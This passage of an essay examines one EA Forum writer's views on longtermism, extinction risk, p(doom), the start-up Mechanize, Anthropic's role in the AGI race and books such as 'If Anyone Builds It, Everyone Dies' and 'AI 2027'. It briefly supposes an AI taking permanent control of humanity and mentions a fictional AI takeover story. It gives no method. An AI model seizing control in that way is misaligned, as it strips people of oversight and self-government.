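His fullest statement is from April 2023, when he closed the series on MacAskill's book with his own opinion of it. He liked the book and thought it well researched. He accepts longtermism, including its claim that we can improve future lives, but thinks the most obvious way to do so is to prevent human extinction from threats such as pandemics and AI. He says the case for preventing extinction doesn't really depend on trillions of future people, because these risks are scary enough for people alive today, though he admits that longtermism strengthens it. He prefers Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which sticks to existential threats and gives several reasons to care about them.

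A rough calculation supports him. About eight billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. By GiveWell's estimate, malaria charities would need $24 million to $40 million to save that many. A project that achieved the same reduction in risk for less money would be more cost-effective than bed nets, even without counting future people. If a trillion future people are counted too, the reduction would be worth about a million lives. Such a project is hard to find because nobody knows how much a given sum spent on AI safety lowers the risk.

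This matters because Willems rejects much of the rest of the book over doubts about tractability. Apart from preventing extinction, he isn't sure people can meaningfully affect most of what MacAskill covers. He would rather work on global poverty and farmed animals than on preventing technological stagnation or value lock-in. He is probably right that bed nets are more certain to help, but he doesn't ask whether work on AI risk is tractable. He could have argued that AI safety already has concrete research problems, while work on preventing lock-in is much vaguer.

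His position is still coherent. In the same video he explains MacAskill's framework for choosing between actions by how significant their effects are, how long they last, and whether the same thing would have happened anyway. Preventing a bad lock-in does extremely well on how long its effects last. But even an enormously important problem can be a poor choice for someone who sees no way to make progress on it. In effect, Willems thinks people can influence the long-term future mainly by preventing extinction. He compares poverty and animal welfare only with lock-in and stagnation, so he leaves open whether he would put them ahead of AI.

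In a sketch of moral philosophy that he posted on the forum and called unpolished, Willems gives a further reason to put living people first. He starts from classical utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering count, and adds a rule against ending a stream of consciousness. People who might be born don't yet have one, so preventing deaths generally comes before adding more people. But he would allow an exception if ending one stream created at least ten times its utility. His example is killing someone who is about to spread a virus that makes everyone infertile. The virus would kill nobody, so he evidently gives possible people considerable weight too. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the first comment shattered the idea.

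### What counts as doom

The review treats AI as an extinction threat and value lock-in as a separate subject. But in his 2022 video on lock-in, Willems had called AI perhaps the scariest way it could happen. If an AI system took permanent control and left people alive, that would be a lock-in, so work to prevent it would count as work on both AI risk and lock-in.

His later comments suggest why he kept the two apart. In a discussion of p(doom), a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster, Willems wrote that he had taken the term to mean literal extinction. He knew that existential risk covers more than extinction, but he had never taken the other outcomes seriously. He had assumed that people who lost control to AI would die out anyway, and that most others assumed this too. He was surprised that the person he was talking to gave these other outcomes a 15–30% chance, and that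 they might include humans living nice lives. He wrote that his assumption was, in retrospect, "probably naive".

In another comment he checked the forecasting study behind a figure of 0.12% for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. He pointed out that the researchers had chosen those forecasters for their scepticism about AI, so the figure is weak evidence of what a random group of expert forecasters would predict. The correction is important because the figure looks like a consensus when quoted alone.

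He was less convincing when he suggested that the study's definition of catastrophe was similar to the classic one. The study defines catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. Under this definition, it would not be a catastrophe if an AI ruled forever over two million comfortable people in a rich economy.

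### The warning about Mechanize

In April 2025, the day after the researchers Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil announced a start-up called Mechanize, Willems posted a warning on the EA Forum. The three founders came from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Their company planned to make virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data, and aimed to fully automate the economy. An AI system can attempt an office task many times in such an environment and learn from its scores, so better environments should make more capable systems.

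Willems feared "another situation like Anthropic", where people with EA connections start a company that ends up making AI more capable instead of protecting humanity's future. He found the founders' vision of abundance appealing, but thought that rushing towards it might make reaching it less likely. He had already asked them on X to explain in detail why they believed their approach was low-risk and good on balance, and had suggested an open debate on the forum. He asked others not to attack the founders personally. He said he had little energy to pursue the matter himself, and wondered whether he was overreacting.

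One person doubted that the founders had failed to consider anything, since they had taken part in the AI safety debate for years, Barnett especially. Willems conceded the point, but asked "what other tool do we have than our voice?" He had read Barnett's latest post and could see how Barnett arrived at views that Willems found concerning, but he was puzzled that anyone could be confident enough to act on them when the stakes were so high.

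He suggested encouraging the founders to take moral uncertainty seriously, which means allowing for doubt about which moral theory is right. He leans towards hedonic act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the best balance of pleasure over suffering, but he often defaults to common-sense morality because he isn't certain enough of it.

Moral uncertainty alone doesn't favour going slowly. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases can see every year of delay as a moral harm, even if they doubt utilitarianism. Willems could make a better argument from common-sense morality, which generally forbids gambling with other people's lives without their consent, even at good odds. His case is also stronger because extinction is permanent, unlike a delay.

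Another commenter pointed to a podcast on which two of the founders seemed to think fully general AI (AGI) was decades away. One said 30 to 40 years. If they believe that, much of the disagreement is about facts, which an appeal to moral uncertainty won't address.

The founders did publish a general reply to their critics that November. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument they could answer. They instead addressed Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom they called the community's central figure, and the book he had just written with Nate Soares. Arguing against doom meets half of Willems's request, but he had also asked why their own approach would do good.

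### Anthropic and the race

An Anthropic employee objected to Willems's comparison, writing that Anthropic's founders had the explicitly altruistic aim of making AI go well, while Mechanize mostly made no such claim. Willems agreed that the distinction was important.

The distinction doesn't resolve the worry Willems had raised on LessWrong, in a comment under Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. He thanked the company for explaining its thinking, then wrote that people who want to do good should look for actions with a high expected value and a low potential downside. He could imagine Anthropic meeting the first condition but didn't see how it met the second, because joining the race to AGI might increase p(doom). Good intentions might make a company more careful, but its competitors still have to keep up with it.

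As an example, he quoted a user called habryka, who had heard that OpenAI learned about the abilities of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, before either company had released a chatbot. Habryka guessed that this had helped prompt OpenAI to build ChatGPT, but put the probability at only about 30%. Another commenter thought Anthropic deserved credit for choosing not to release Claude first.

Willems could have made his case without the rumour. In its own statement, the company warns that rapid progress may set off races in which corporations or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. An Anthropic researcher said in the same thread that colleagues, on average, gave roughly equal weight to the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. With those odds, the company can't claim that the downside is low, and the researcher called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario, in which alignment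 may be impossible, "absolutely terrifying".

Anthropic can reply that others would build the same systems anyway, and that some safety problems appear only in very capable models. The fair comparison is then with a race Anthropic had stayed out of, which nobody can observe. Willems's test is also too strict as he words it, because leaving the field to less careful companies also has a large downside.

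He went further and said he was extremely worried that the EA and LessWrong community had "so far only increased AI risk". That community has produced a lot of safety research, so "only" is hard to defend, although the harm could still outweigh the good. He said he had tried before to contact the company about his worries, and that an email to its newly listed address had bounced. Nobody in the thread answered his question. In another LessWrong comment, Willems asked someone discussing AI as an investment whether reducing p(doom) wasn't a good reason to keep out.

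### How to tell the public

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, everyone will die, and they call for an international halt. Much of the argument among people already worried about AI was over whether the book would persuade anyone else.

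Willems tried to read the book as a layperson and thought it did "a really great job". He was replying to a critical review by the author of another popular book on AI risk, who wanted at least 20% more argument, fewer parables and a workable plan. Willems thought the length was right for newcomers, because answering even a few of their likely objections would add far more than 20%. The book proposes that nobody may own more than eight GPUs, the chips used to train AI, without monitoring, and Willems would have set that limit higher. But he didn't mind that the authors gave few details of how a ban would work, since they admitted what they didn't know and might inspire readers who knew more.

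Willems and the reviewer disagreed most about the middle of the book, a story in which an AI takes over. The reviewer wanted a range of reasonable extrapolations from real events, because too many people already think of AI risk as science fiction. Willems felt very confident that most readers would much prefer a clear story, and that this one answered the common question of exactly how AI would kill us all.

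Buck Shlegeris, who had assessed the channel's first grant, came to a similar view of those chapters. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he called the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. But he thought the last part was pretty bad, and the book didn't convince him of its thesis. Transformer's *Book Review* called it a chore to read. Willems had been worried by complaints of that kind, and had never managed to finish anything by Yudkowsky. He enjoyed this book, including the parables, but acknowledged that his low expectations may have helped and that it might still be too "sci-fi" for laypeople.

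None of these readers was new to the subject, and people who know an argument tend to fill in its gaps without noticing. Willems has at least spent years writing for outsiders. But his channel has a small audience, so there is little reason to trust his instincts about the general public over the reviewer's.

Someone wrote a long defence of the book on LessWrong, and Willems also thanked them for saying "almost exactly what I've been thinking". That writer put the chance that everyone would die if someone built such an AI at about 60%, and the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe at about 80%. Willems's thanks don't necessarily mean he shares these estimates, and he gave none of his own.

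He took a similar view of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass humans. In an undated LessWrong comment, Willems said he understood the "epistemic health concerns", presumably the fear that a gripping story makes people more certain than the evidence justifies. He still thought the scenario was great, because he doubted that the alternatives would have gained as much attention. He thought real timelines were probably longer, but guessed that it would still do more good than harm as long as readers understood the dangers and found the sequence of events believable enough.

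Willems's preference for stories makes sense, since he had moved his own channel towards storytelling. But as the book's reviewer pointed out, adding detail to a scenario makes it feel more plausible while making it less likely to come true. A date in the title makes this problem worse. If 2027 passes without a catastrophe, some readers will conclude that the danger was imaginary, including those who understood the warning in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares run less of this risk because they make no confident claim about when superintelligence will arrive. Willems praised the caveats around their story, but didn't say how *AI 2027* could keep readers from fixing on the year.

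### Wytham Abbey

Willems asked an EA institution to explain itself before he asked the same of AI companies. His question about Wytham Abbey, posted about a month after FTX collapsed, has 139 points in his list of posts, more than three times as many as any of his posts about videos. *The case for transparent spending* has 19 points and 13 comments.

The points don't show that readers shared his doubts, since people also vote for questions they want answered. But Willems took a risk by asking it under his own name, because his channel depended on the movement's grants.
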